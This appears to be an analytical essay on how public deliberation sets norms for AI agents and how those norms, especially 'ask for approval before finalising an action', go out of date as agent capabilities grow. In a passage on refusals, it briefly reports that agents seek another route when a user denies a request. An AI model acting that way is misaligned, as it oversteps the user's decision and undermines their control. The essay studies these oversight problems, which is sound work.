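# Keeping publicly deliberated norms for AI agents up to date as the agents' capabilities change

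## How public deliberation sets norms for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone by using tools and acting on other systems. To book a trip, for example, it can search airline sites, check dates against the user's calendar, enter a passport number and pay. Someone has to decide how much an agent may do before it checks with the user. The companies that build agents mostly decide this themselves, but in recent years a few have also asked members of the public similar questions.

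A norm is a statement of how an agent should behave. A precise norm, such as "ask the user before any payment above 50 dollars", is a rule. A broad norm, such as "take care with other people's money", is a standard, and the agent has to work out what it requires in each case. An agent's norm set is all the norms in force for it at one time. Some developers publish their norm sets, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that such documents are very effective at steering what models do, which is one reason it matters who writes them.

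In public deliberation, members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and then state a considered view. An ordinary opinion poll skips the learning and the discussion. An elicitation round is one complete exercise, from recruiting people to publishing the result. A round usually takes months, and agents' capabilities also change within months, so a norm may be out of date by the time an agent follows it.

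One established method is Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin, now director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, introduced in the 1990s. Organisers poll a sample of the population that is as close to random as they can manage, give everyone the same balanced briefing, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the aim as finding out what people would think about an issue if they could consider it under good conditions. Participants do not have to agree, so the method produces a record of their opinions before and after deliberation, which somebody else still has to turn into a norm.

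### Actions as well as answers

The first rounds on generative AI dealt with chatbots. Participants in an earlier forum with Meta considered whether a chatbot may be offensive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who did not use chatbots were much less willing to accept this than users, though gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after deliberation. Such a norm governs what a system writes. The user then decides what to do with the answer, so a bad answer usually leads to harm only through a person's choice.

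An agent can act without the user deciding on each step. Norms for agents therefore have to cover permissions, such as whether the agent may open the mailbox or only the calendar, and spending, since it may buy a non-refundable fare the user didn't want. They also have to cover side effects on people who never asked for the agent's help, such as a colleague whose meeting it moves. Nobody is watching during most of a long task, so norms must also specify when the agent stops and waits.

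The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI, lists the open questions in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*: how much leeway agents should have when they act for users, and how to balance convenience, privacy, speed and efficacy against oversight. It also points out that agents are being deployed in the meantime, which settles these questions in practice. If deliberation is slow, the developer's defaults apply until it finishes.

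### Six steps, and where the time goes

Turning a public's views into an agent's behaviour takes six steps: framing the question, informing and hearing the public, aggregating their views, writing the norm, putting it into the agent, and checking what the agent then does. Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents is a good example, partly because it has visibly completed only the first three.

Framing began with the sponsors. The lab's first announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, named Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with the Collective Intelligence Project as adviser. A later notice, *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*, announced two more companies, for a total of six. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people think agents should be used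 and where they see the most value in them. This step takes time because the sponsors must agree on what to ask, and the briefing materials must be ones that no side can call slanted. All six companies had joined by early September 2025, when an article in Tech Policy Press listed them, and the deliberation took place at least two months later, in November.

Outside reviewers checked the briefings for balance and accuracy. They included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University and a technology institute in Jodhpur. Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels. The Collective Intelligence Project advised the Forum, supplied it with survey findings and helped check its materials, so the review was a little less independent than it appears from the list of reviewers. There is no evidence that this tilted the briefings.

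The second step, informing and hearing the public, took place online. The lab reports in *People Shaping AI* that 503 people from the United States and India, in nationally representative samples, deliberated in November 2025 on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, where software does the moderating. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three earlier events on the same platform, gives the routine:

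- Participants receive a summary of the arguments for and against each proposal, on an agenda of three to six items.
- Small groups (ideally 8 to 15 people, according to Gelauff and colleagues) meet in parallel rooms. A visible queue gives each speaker up to 45 seconds before the turn passes on.
- Each group then drafts, edits and ranks questions for a panel of experts.

A focused session can take just two hours. Gelauff and colleagues explain that meeting online avoids the delays of arranging travel, a venue and catering, though organisers still have to handle recruitment and coordination. On whether the online format lowers quality, they cite a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to an in-person meeting, an ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. The result needs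 some caution because Gelauff and colleagues built the platform and the trial is still under review, but random assignment is the right design for comparing the formats.

A Deliberative Poll aggregates opinions by comparing participants' answers before and after deliberation, typically against a control group that did not deliberate. The computation is quick, but analysis, write-up and release take longer. Stanford's announcement of the findings dates from 2026, since it describes the 2026 forum as "later this year", and Meta's results page is marked as updated on 17 March 2026, four months after the event.

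Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medical and financial matters. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. In both countries, people preferred agents that adapt to their culture and wanted them to ask about cultural norms instead of inferring them from location or language. Meta adds that participants consistently prioritised being told when they are dealing with an agent.

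The lab's announcement and Meta's summary give the direction of these changes but no before-and-after percentages, although Meta's page links to a full report by the lab. "More open" could mean that a small minority grew slightly or that a majority changed its mind. This difference matters when writing a norm, because a safeguard that persuades most people justifies a firmer rule than one that persuades a few.

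In the fourth step, the work passes from the public to experts, who write the norm. Rose (2026), who helped to set up Meta's forums with Stanford, favours this division of labour in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, with the public defining values and priorities and experts working out the technical implementation. This step has been slow in the Forum's case. More than seven months after the public deliberated, the lab was still gathering material for the text that companies might apply. It announced an invitation-only symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, for 27 July 2026, and asked industry leaders, researchers and policymakers for papers of one to three pages. It said the effort "will include" guidelines and best practices for building agents.

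A developer can put a finished norm into an agent in three ways. It can train the model on the norm, which usually means waiting for the next round of training. It can add the norm to the instructions that the model receives with every task, which takes hours but relies on the model to comply. Or it can build the norm into the surrounding software, for instance a payment tool that will not run until the user has clicked, but such software works reliably only for the actions its designers foresaw. The six companies in the Forum sell very different products, so each would have to do this work separately.

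The last step is to test the agent in constructed situations and compare what it does with what the public wanted. The Collective Intelligence Project says in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that it is building an evaluation framework for this, which will use its survey findings to test, among other things, how agents balance permission against speed. Test-writing can hardly start until the norm is precise enough to tell whether an agent has broken it, so a delay in drafting the norm also delays testing. If the agent fails, the developer has to return to an earlier step.

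The adoption delay is the time between people stating their views and agents acting on the resulting norm. For the Forum, this delay began in November 2025, and none of the six companies has since announced that its agents follow a norm taken from the findings.

### What the companies promised

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to publish the findings and hold public webinars about them. The companies promised much less. Cohere spoke of strengthening standards across the industry, and PayPal of insights that could help shape agentic commerce. Meta's vice president for AI policy said that community forums help to inform how the company innovates. Microsoft said it wanted to understand public perspectives better, and DoorDash said it was proud to take part. The lab's announcements quote nobody from Oracle. No company commits in these statements to adopting a finding or to explaining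 why it declined one. The lab presented the Forum as a way to improve "product market fit", build trust with users and support industry standards "over time".

DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes consultation run by AI companies more broadly: the companies set the agenda, the public's input does not bind them, and online-only formats with narrow samples fall below established democratic standards. The Forum avoids some of these problems, since a university convened it, outsiders vetted the materials and the samples were nationally representative. But participants only advised, and the companies kept the decision. Frazier's untried proposal is closer to a binding arrangement: 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three model constitutions, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to win US federal contracts. The lack of a binding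 commitment delays adoption as well as weakening legitimacy, because a company with no duty to adopt a norm has no deadline for doing so.

A second round was due in 2026. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join and that the discussion would widen. The lab had posted no results from it on its pages by early October 2026. A seminar notice on Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* page mentions a recently completed "2026" forum, but it links to the 2025 findings and names the same six companies, so this is almost certainly the November 2025 event. The lab and Meta have also published results from a forum of 550 people in the same two countries, in *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. Participants discussed devices such as smart glasses and who should control what they record. The forum did not revisit what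 people had said about agents and approval.

### One norm to follow: approval before an action is final

The most concrete norm to come out of the Forum is "Ask for approval before finalising an action". In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than a thousand people, around eight in ten also preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that made them slower. The survey did not include the briefings and group discussion of a Deliberative Poll, so its figure should not be used in place of the Forum's missing percentages.

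The participants said they would be more open to risky uses if safeguards such as approval were in place, which is not strictly the same as adopting this norm. A company could cite that finding to justify requiring approval for every action, requiring it only for medical and financial ones, or letting users switch the requirement off once they trust the agent. Sending an email is final in a way that drafting one is not, but the norm's wording leaves open whether accepting a calendar invitation or moving money between a user's own accounts is final too. It also leaves open whether one approval can cover a batch of forty purchases, and whether the agent should wait until morning or give up if the user is asleep. Whoever writes the norm has to settle these questions, and most of the answers depend on what agents can do at the time. For example, approving each action is a much larger burden when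 an agent takes three hundred actions overnight than when it takes three in an afternoon.

The lab hopes that informed public opinion can provide "durable steers" in a fast-moving field, but it also ties the priorities it found to "this early phase of agentic development and adoption". Both could be true, because people may always want control over what an agent does for them, even if the form of control they asked for in November 2025 suits only the agents of about that date.

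If so, four questions follow. When is it worth asking the public about approval again? What should an agent do in the meantime, where the old norm fits badly or no norm applies? How do companies move running agents, and the people who rely on them, from one version of the norm to the next? And how can they keep an outdated approval rule from becoming permanent without making it so easy to change that the people who asked for it can no longer count on it?

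## How long deliberation takes and how fast agents change

How outdated an approval rule is by the time agents follow it depends on how long deliberation takes and how much agents improve in the meantime. The figures for deliberation have many gaps, and those for agents are unreliable from about March 2026 onward.

### Five processes and their dates

The table covers four exercises that dealt wholly or partly with AI, and one much older medical reform, included as an extreme example of a slow process. "Launch" is the organisers' first public commitment to hold the exercise, and "result" is the finished set of findings or recommendations. An empty cell means there is no published date or duration.

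| Exercise | Participants | Time in session | Launch to result | Result to a change in a system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 | | | About 5 months, for one principle |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI (2023) | 1,545 | One weekend | About 10 months | |
| Snohomish County civic assembly on AI (2026) | 40 (29 in some accounts) | About 40 hours over three weekends | 10 to 11 months | |
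| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | About 150 | Three sessions | 3 months, not counting preparation | |
| US kidney allocation reform | | | 20 years, reported for the whole process | Counted in the 20 years |

Collective Constitutional AI is the only AI exercise with a date in the last column. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of American adults to help write the principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Software then sorted the voters into opinion groups (there turned out to be two) and gave each statement *s* a score for consensus across the groups:

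GAC(s) = the product, over all groups g, of P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The team arrived at that cutoff by keeping the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

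Participants got instructions and a page of frequently asked questions but did not discuss anything with each other, so this was not public deliberation in the full sense. Casting 34 votes on one-sentence statements probably took minutes. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future.

Training took more effort than voting. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, published on 17 October 2023, reports that the training was harder than expected. Early versions responded to "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous replies, and the team doubted that it could have managed without the original developers of the training method. The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, and the one with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested while doing equally well at language and mathematics.

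In March 2024, Anthropic put one new principle into a product. According to the company's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), it tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. About half of the public's concepts already overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, so the company had fewer than 95 new ideas to adopt, but one principle in five months is still a small result. Less than two years later, in January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone rules with a text that explains the reasons behind its principles, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026).

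Meta's forum included briefings, small-group discussion and expert panels. Meta announced it in June 2023 (Democracy Technologies, 2023), and participants worked through 38 proposals online over the weekend of 28 and 29 October. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings the following April. To recruit participants, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and invited 3,974 of those who were interested, of whom 1,545 took part and completed the final survey.

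The county council in Snohomish County, Washington, voted 3-1 in July 2025 for an assembly on how the county government should use AI. According to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), invitations were expected to go out in February 2026. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* dates the first session to the weekend of 2 May, and Barrett and Greene, who write about local government, date the final list of recommendations to 6 and 7 June. The National Civic League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give the number of participants as 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives 29, perhaps because some dropped out. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy, also gives 29 and estimates that each spent around 40 hours on the work. That makes about 1,160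 hours in total, which is consistent with New America's figure of more than 1,000.

The residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The council recognised their work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors told KNKX that they would consider adopting the recommendations into law, but set no deadline.

The European panel brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states and produced 23 recommendations. AI was only one of its topics, alongside media literacy, safe social media and crisis preparedness. The Brussels Times reports that the recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work on democratic resilience, so here too nothing has to change by a set date.

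The kidney reform is the one case in which consultation clearly rewrote a working algorithm. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, concern arose in the early 2000s about how the United States allocated donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates went through numerous rounds of feedback, and the new algorithm weighs ten variables. Tessler and colleagues say the process took 20 years, but they rely on an account that David Robinson published in 2022, after the reform was complete. Twenty years is therefore about the longest it could have taken, and the true figure may be well below that. Either way, the reform shows how slow consultation can get when every trade-off is contested and a mistake can be fatal.

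### Where the months go

In the cases with known dates, deliberation took up very little of the total time. Meta's process lasted about ten months, and its forum took two days of that. Preparing for the forum took four to five months, and analysis and writing afterward took five to six. In Snohomish, commissioning took nine to ten months, from the council's vote to the first session, and the assembly then finished in five weeks.

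Adoption could well be the longest stage, but almost nobody has completed it. The approval norm from Stanford's forum has awaited adoption for eleven months, and the Collective Intelligence Project concedes in *Alignment Assemblies* (2023) that most such processes, including its own, are only advisory.

In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a global consultation, held mainly online because she thinks no other format is fast enough. She would reach people through the big AI platforms, which might shorten recruitment a great deal. But Meta's forum was online and still took ten months, so the format alone won't fix the delay. Some of the waiting is also useful, because outside reviewers need time to check the briefings. AI tools may shorten some of these stages, but speeding up the session itself would have saved Meta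 two days at most.

### How METR measures what agents can do

The Collective Intelligence Project noticed the problem of pace in 2023, when OpenAI released a suite of new tools only seven months after GPT-4. Product launches are a crude measure of progress, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a better one.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs a model on the same tasks and records which ones the model completes. Longer tasks are generally harder for models, so METR can fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model's own running time may be much shorter or longer,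 so a one-hour horizon does not mean that it can work unattended for an hour.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
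| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the later of these four are probably a little high. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

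The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), got 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic says roughly four months. Four months is a reasonable central figure for the recent pace. A cautious figure is seven months, METR's original rounded estimate for 2019 to 2025.

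METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half. METR published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but does not regard it as robust. The series therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring.

### How much changes during the delay

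If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(t/d) times as long as at the start. Put the adoption delay *L* in place of *t*, and the growth over the delay is:

growth factor = 2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 12 months | Delay of 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |

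If people deliberate about an agent with a two-hour horizon and the company adopts their norm a year later, the horizon by then will be 16 hours on the faster assumption and between six and seven hours on the slower one. The choice of doubling time makes little difference with a three-month delay, but with a two-year delay the faster assumption gives a horizon about six times as long as the slower one. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the 8 in the table would be about 17.

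The horizon more than doubles if the delay is longer than the doubling time, which is four months at the recent pace. All of the dated cases took longer than that. Collective Constitutional AI took about five months to go from publication to product, not counting the time between the votes and publication, and the horizon would now grow by a factor of 2.4 in five months. The delay since the Stanford forum is eleven months so far, in which the horizon would have grown by a factor of 6.7 on the faster assumption and 3 on the slower one.

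Models improved faster than this over one short period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the month the Stanford forum met. By March 2026, when Meta last updated its results page, METR was evaluating a model with a time horizon at least three times as long. A four-month doubling time predicts a horizon only twice as long. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the second model's horizon is at the limit of what METR can measure.

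Time spent before participants meet does not count towards the adoption delay, but it can leave the agenda out of date. Organisers can update a briefing until the last week, so participants need not form their views on old facts. The agenda is harder to change once sponsors and reviewers have agreed on it. If a forum on agents took as long to prepare as the Snohomish assembly, at least nine months, horizons would grow almost fivefold at the faster rate before participants met.

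### From longer tasks to outdated norms

How outdated a norm becomes when tasks grow eightfold depends on how sensitive the norm is to task length. Some norms barely depend on it. If people want an agent to disclose that it is an AI, they will probably want this whether its tasks last ten minutes or ten days. For other norms, task length matters only over part of the range. A rule that assumes the user is watching stops working well when tasks grow from minutes to hours, because the user walks away, but going from eight hours to 16 makes much less difference.

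Conversely, a norm can go out of date through a change that time horizons don't measure. While moderating the statements for Collective Constitutional AI, the team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, so the public never voted on it. The team also removed a request that the AI keep up with current events, and Claude models still did not search the web in March 2024. An agent with a browser and an email account can do both. The technical reason for excluding the statement on reporting crimes no longer holds because agents have gained access to tools, which has little to do with the length of the tasks they can complete.

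METR's tasks also differ from most of what people ask agents to do. They are largely self-contained technical problems with a clear test of success, whereas booking a family holiday involves vague wishes, other people's calendars and unreliable websites. A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for comparing models but is far too low for payments. An agent's horizon at the reliability a bank would demand is far shorter than the headline number, so norms about money may need updating less urgently than the table suggests.

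Deployment adds a further delay. An agent that could run a household's finances can't do so until someone connects the accounts, and many people and companies will be slow to do that. But this may not hold for every product. DemNext points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A new ability added in an update to an app people already have could spread just as quickly, since nobody has to install anything.

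Public attitudes probably change even more slowly, though the evidence is indirect. In Meta's forum, Chang and colleagues asked participants whether AI has a positive impact. The share who thought so rose during the deliberation from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, the largest shift among the four countries. If a weekend of briefings and argument moves opinion by less than nine points, a year of ordinary life may not move it much further. But that was a general question about AI, and people's views on a particular permission could change a lot after one bad experience with an agent. No one has measured how out of date the approval norm is, which would take a second round on the Stanford forum's questions.

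## What makes a deliberated norm go out of date

An approval rule can become outdated even if nobody changes their mind about it. A norm is out of date to the extent that it differs from the one the same public would choose today, knowing the current facts. That choice depends on both values and facts, so a change in either can make the norm outdated. The facts change when agents gain a kind of action nobody discussed, a safeguard stops being workable, error rates change, or many agents acting together have effects that one agent did not. Such changes may call for different wording even if the public's values stay the same. People's opinions change only when their values or experience do.

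### Actions nobody discussed

The norm "Ask for approval before finalising an action" works well for a purchase, where the user can see the product and the price, but much less well for running a computer program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. An agent that runs programs can therefore follow the norm and still do things the user never saw.

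The norm also doesn't specify what a refusal means. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to that route, for instance because it touched private data, but it is overreach if the user objected to the task itself. An agent that can try only one route doesn't raise this problem, so people deliberating about such an agent would have no reason to discuss it.

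Better preparation would not have caught every such gap, because developers miss them too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, including 16 newly documented by the scientists involved. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues chose cases because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common surprises are. But a forum with a two-hour session can't list everything a system might do if specialists can't.

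### Approval at ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a user needs ten seconds to read and approve a request. Ten requests a day would take less than two minutes and ten thousand almost 28 hours, but people stop reading well before the number gets that high.

The best numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally required approval for every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show much about how carefully users check them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about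 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product, and real users may do better than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. Part of the decline may also arise because people who click through fastest reach 50 prompts soonest. Still, independent evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

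Fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but even a fresh and careful user would find some actions hard to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a user might reasonably approve copying a customer list into a folder, and on another day approve sharing that folder with a supplier. The harm comes from combining the two actions, and neither prompt shows that combination.

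Anthropic responded by introducing the automated check as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and making it the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. So within a year of the Stanford forum, a major developer that had not taken part in it was moving away from having people approve each action, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

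Whether an automated check preserves the value behind an approval norm depends on why people wanted approval. If they wanted to prevent harm, a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands serves them better than a prompt that catches 14%. If they wanted to make the decision themselves, the automated check takes away what they asked for. The published summaries of the forum mention both safety and user control, so they don't settle which mattered more. Asking users to approve whole plans might preserve more of both. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. When a safeguard breaks down, the facts have changed, but choosing a replacement can also raise a question of values that the original wording let everyone skip.

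### Error rates

Approval costs time and prevents some mistakes. In a simple model, asking is worthwhile when

p × c × h > t

where *p* is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions the user catches, *h* is the harm from one that gets through, and *t* is the cost of the user's attention. Take an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, a user who catches half the mistakes, and a typical harm of 200 dollars. Each request then prevents 5 dollars of harm on average, which easily justifies 50 cents' worth of attention. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the benefit falls to 10 cents and the request is no longer worth making. For a payment where a mistake would cost 20,000 dollars, the benefit is still 10 dollars. The same public, with the same attitude to risk, might therefore replace "ask every time" with "ask above a certain amount".

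An agent with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it takes more actions. An agent that takes three actions and gets 5% of them wrong makes 0.15 mistakes on average. If it later takes 300 actions and gets 0.5% wrong, it makes 1.5 mistakes on average, ten times as many, even though its error rate per action has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

Agents' reliability also improves faster in some kinds of work than in others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that agents do unusually well at programming because software can check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work, by contrast, has to be assessed by a qualified person. A single approval rule for all kinds of work would therefore go out of date much sooner for programming than for legal work.

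Some norms don't depend on error rates, so better accuracy would not make them out of date. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 70.6% of respondents said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even assuming it decides more accurately than humans. One widely endorsed reason was that humans should decide because they live with the result.

### Many agents acting together

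The approval norm was designed for one user and one agent. Suppose a thousand people have agents that each reserve tables at three restaurants, planning to cancel two of the reservations the next day. Every user approves and every reservation is refundable, but on Saturday evening the restaurants have many empty tables. No individual approval was unreasonable. The people harmed were never asked, and asking the users more often wouldn't have helped.

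Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can act on such failures. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change the whole system. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own part. In open environments, such as the public internet, there is no central authority, and some failures appear only across the whole population of agents. The restaurant example belongs to this third setting. A norm that expressed the same concern for other people would have to apply to platforms as well as users, and either limit what agents may reserve in total or give restaurants a way to identify duplicate bookings.

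Approval also becomes ambiguous when agents delegate tasks to other agents. If a travel-booking agent delegates the hotel reservation to another company's agent, the reservation may be final for one company before the other has consulted its user. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that oversight can reach its capacity before humans can intervene.

### When people change

People who have used agents for a year may want something different from what they wanted before trying one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents, in which experienced users automatically approved the agent's actions more often but also interrupted it more often. These users still seem to want control, but in a different form.

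Behaviour is poor evidence of opinion. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. In Anthropic's data, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A company could read this as the public abandoning the approval norm, but it could equally be people coping with a safeguard that no longer works, which would be a change in the facts rather than in opinion.

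It is hard to predict from other norms how quickly opinion will change. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which some social norms persist for decades while others shift rapidly once enough people have adopted the new one. Public smoking became unacceptable quickly, largely through informal disapproval before comprehensive bans arrived. Laws can also change opinion, as researchers showed by studying attitudes in US states that legalised gay marriage at different times. If norms for agents work the same way, people may come to like approval prompts because agents have them, or stop missing them once they are gone.

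### Why precise rules age faster

Detailed norms go out of date more easily than general ones. "Ask the user before any payment above 50 dollars" goes out of date when prices rise, or when agents start making a hundred payments of 49 dollars, while "Take care with other people's money" still applies in both cases. Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* credits Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) with the point that detailed rules are more prone to obsolescence when circumstances change. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour fixes the answer in advance, whereas a court applying "reasonable care" is given only the kind of thing to consider. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes a sandbox, a closed-off area with exact limits on what the agent can reach, as safe but high-maintenance because each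 new capability needs configuring.

Fon and Parisi turn the idea into a model. With some of their variables held fixed, lawmakers choose the specificity *s* that maximises

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

*N* is how often people apply the law, *V* is its value each time, and *ω* is how fast it becomes obsolete. *F* is the cost of writing it, and *C* is the cost of applying it once. More detail raises the writing cost but makes each application cheaper and more predictable. The best level of detail is higher when people apply the law more often, because the writing cost is paid only once, and lower when the law becomes obsolete faster. The second result more or less follows from the assumption that detail adds less value when the law becomes obsolete faster, which is reasonable, but the model doesn't test it.

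AI agents apply an approval norm an enormous number of times, which favours a precise rule, but their circumstances change quickly, which favours a broad standard. Fon and Parisi's model gives no general answer when both the frequency of application and the pace of change increase. Citing this literature to argue that norms for agents should be broad therefore leaves out the effect that favours precise rules.

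Standards are also less predictable than rules. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a norm that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. A user whose agent must ask before spending more than 50 dollars knows it will ask before paying 80 and can plan around that, while a user whose agent is told to "take care" can't know whether it will ask.

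The other drawback of a standard is that it gives the agent discretion. In law, an independent judge decides what reasonable care required of a driver, whereas an agent decides for itself what a standard requires and acts on that immediately. A new model may interpret the same sentence differently from the old one, so the norm can change in practice while its text stays the same. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, makes the parallel point that legal standards can change implicitly, which makes them harder to predict. He also notes that rules needn't be slow to change, since legislators often revise detailed tax codes. A precise rule goes out of date sooner than a standard, but people can see when it has.

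Fon and Parisi describe a compromise that Jeremy Bentham proposed in the eighteenth century, in which the public learns general standards and judges make rules for individual cases. For agents, the public would set the standard, and a company would attach numbers that it could update, such as the 50 dollars. The company would then have a good deal of power over what the standard means.

### Telling a real change from noise

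If 60% of one forum wants AI agents to get approval for every payment, and 54% of a new forum does a year later, the public may not have changed its mind. People don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing has happened in between.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how stable people's moral preferences are by asking them which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients recurred, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make people less likely to recognise them. The first study analysed responses from 19 of its 30 recruits and the second from 52 of 82, because many participants did not answer enough questions.

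When nearly everyone agreed on a pair of patients, individuals departed from their own usual choice about 1% of the time or less. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues put the figure at around 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. People took longer over their inconsistent answers, which suggests they weren't being careless. They wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal according to the participants' own priorities.

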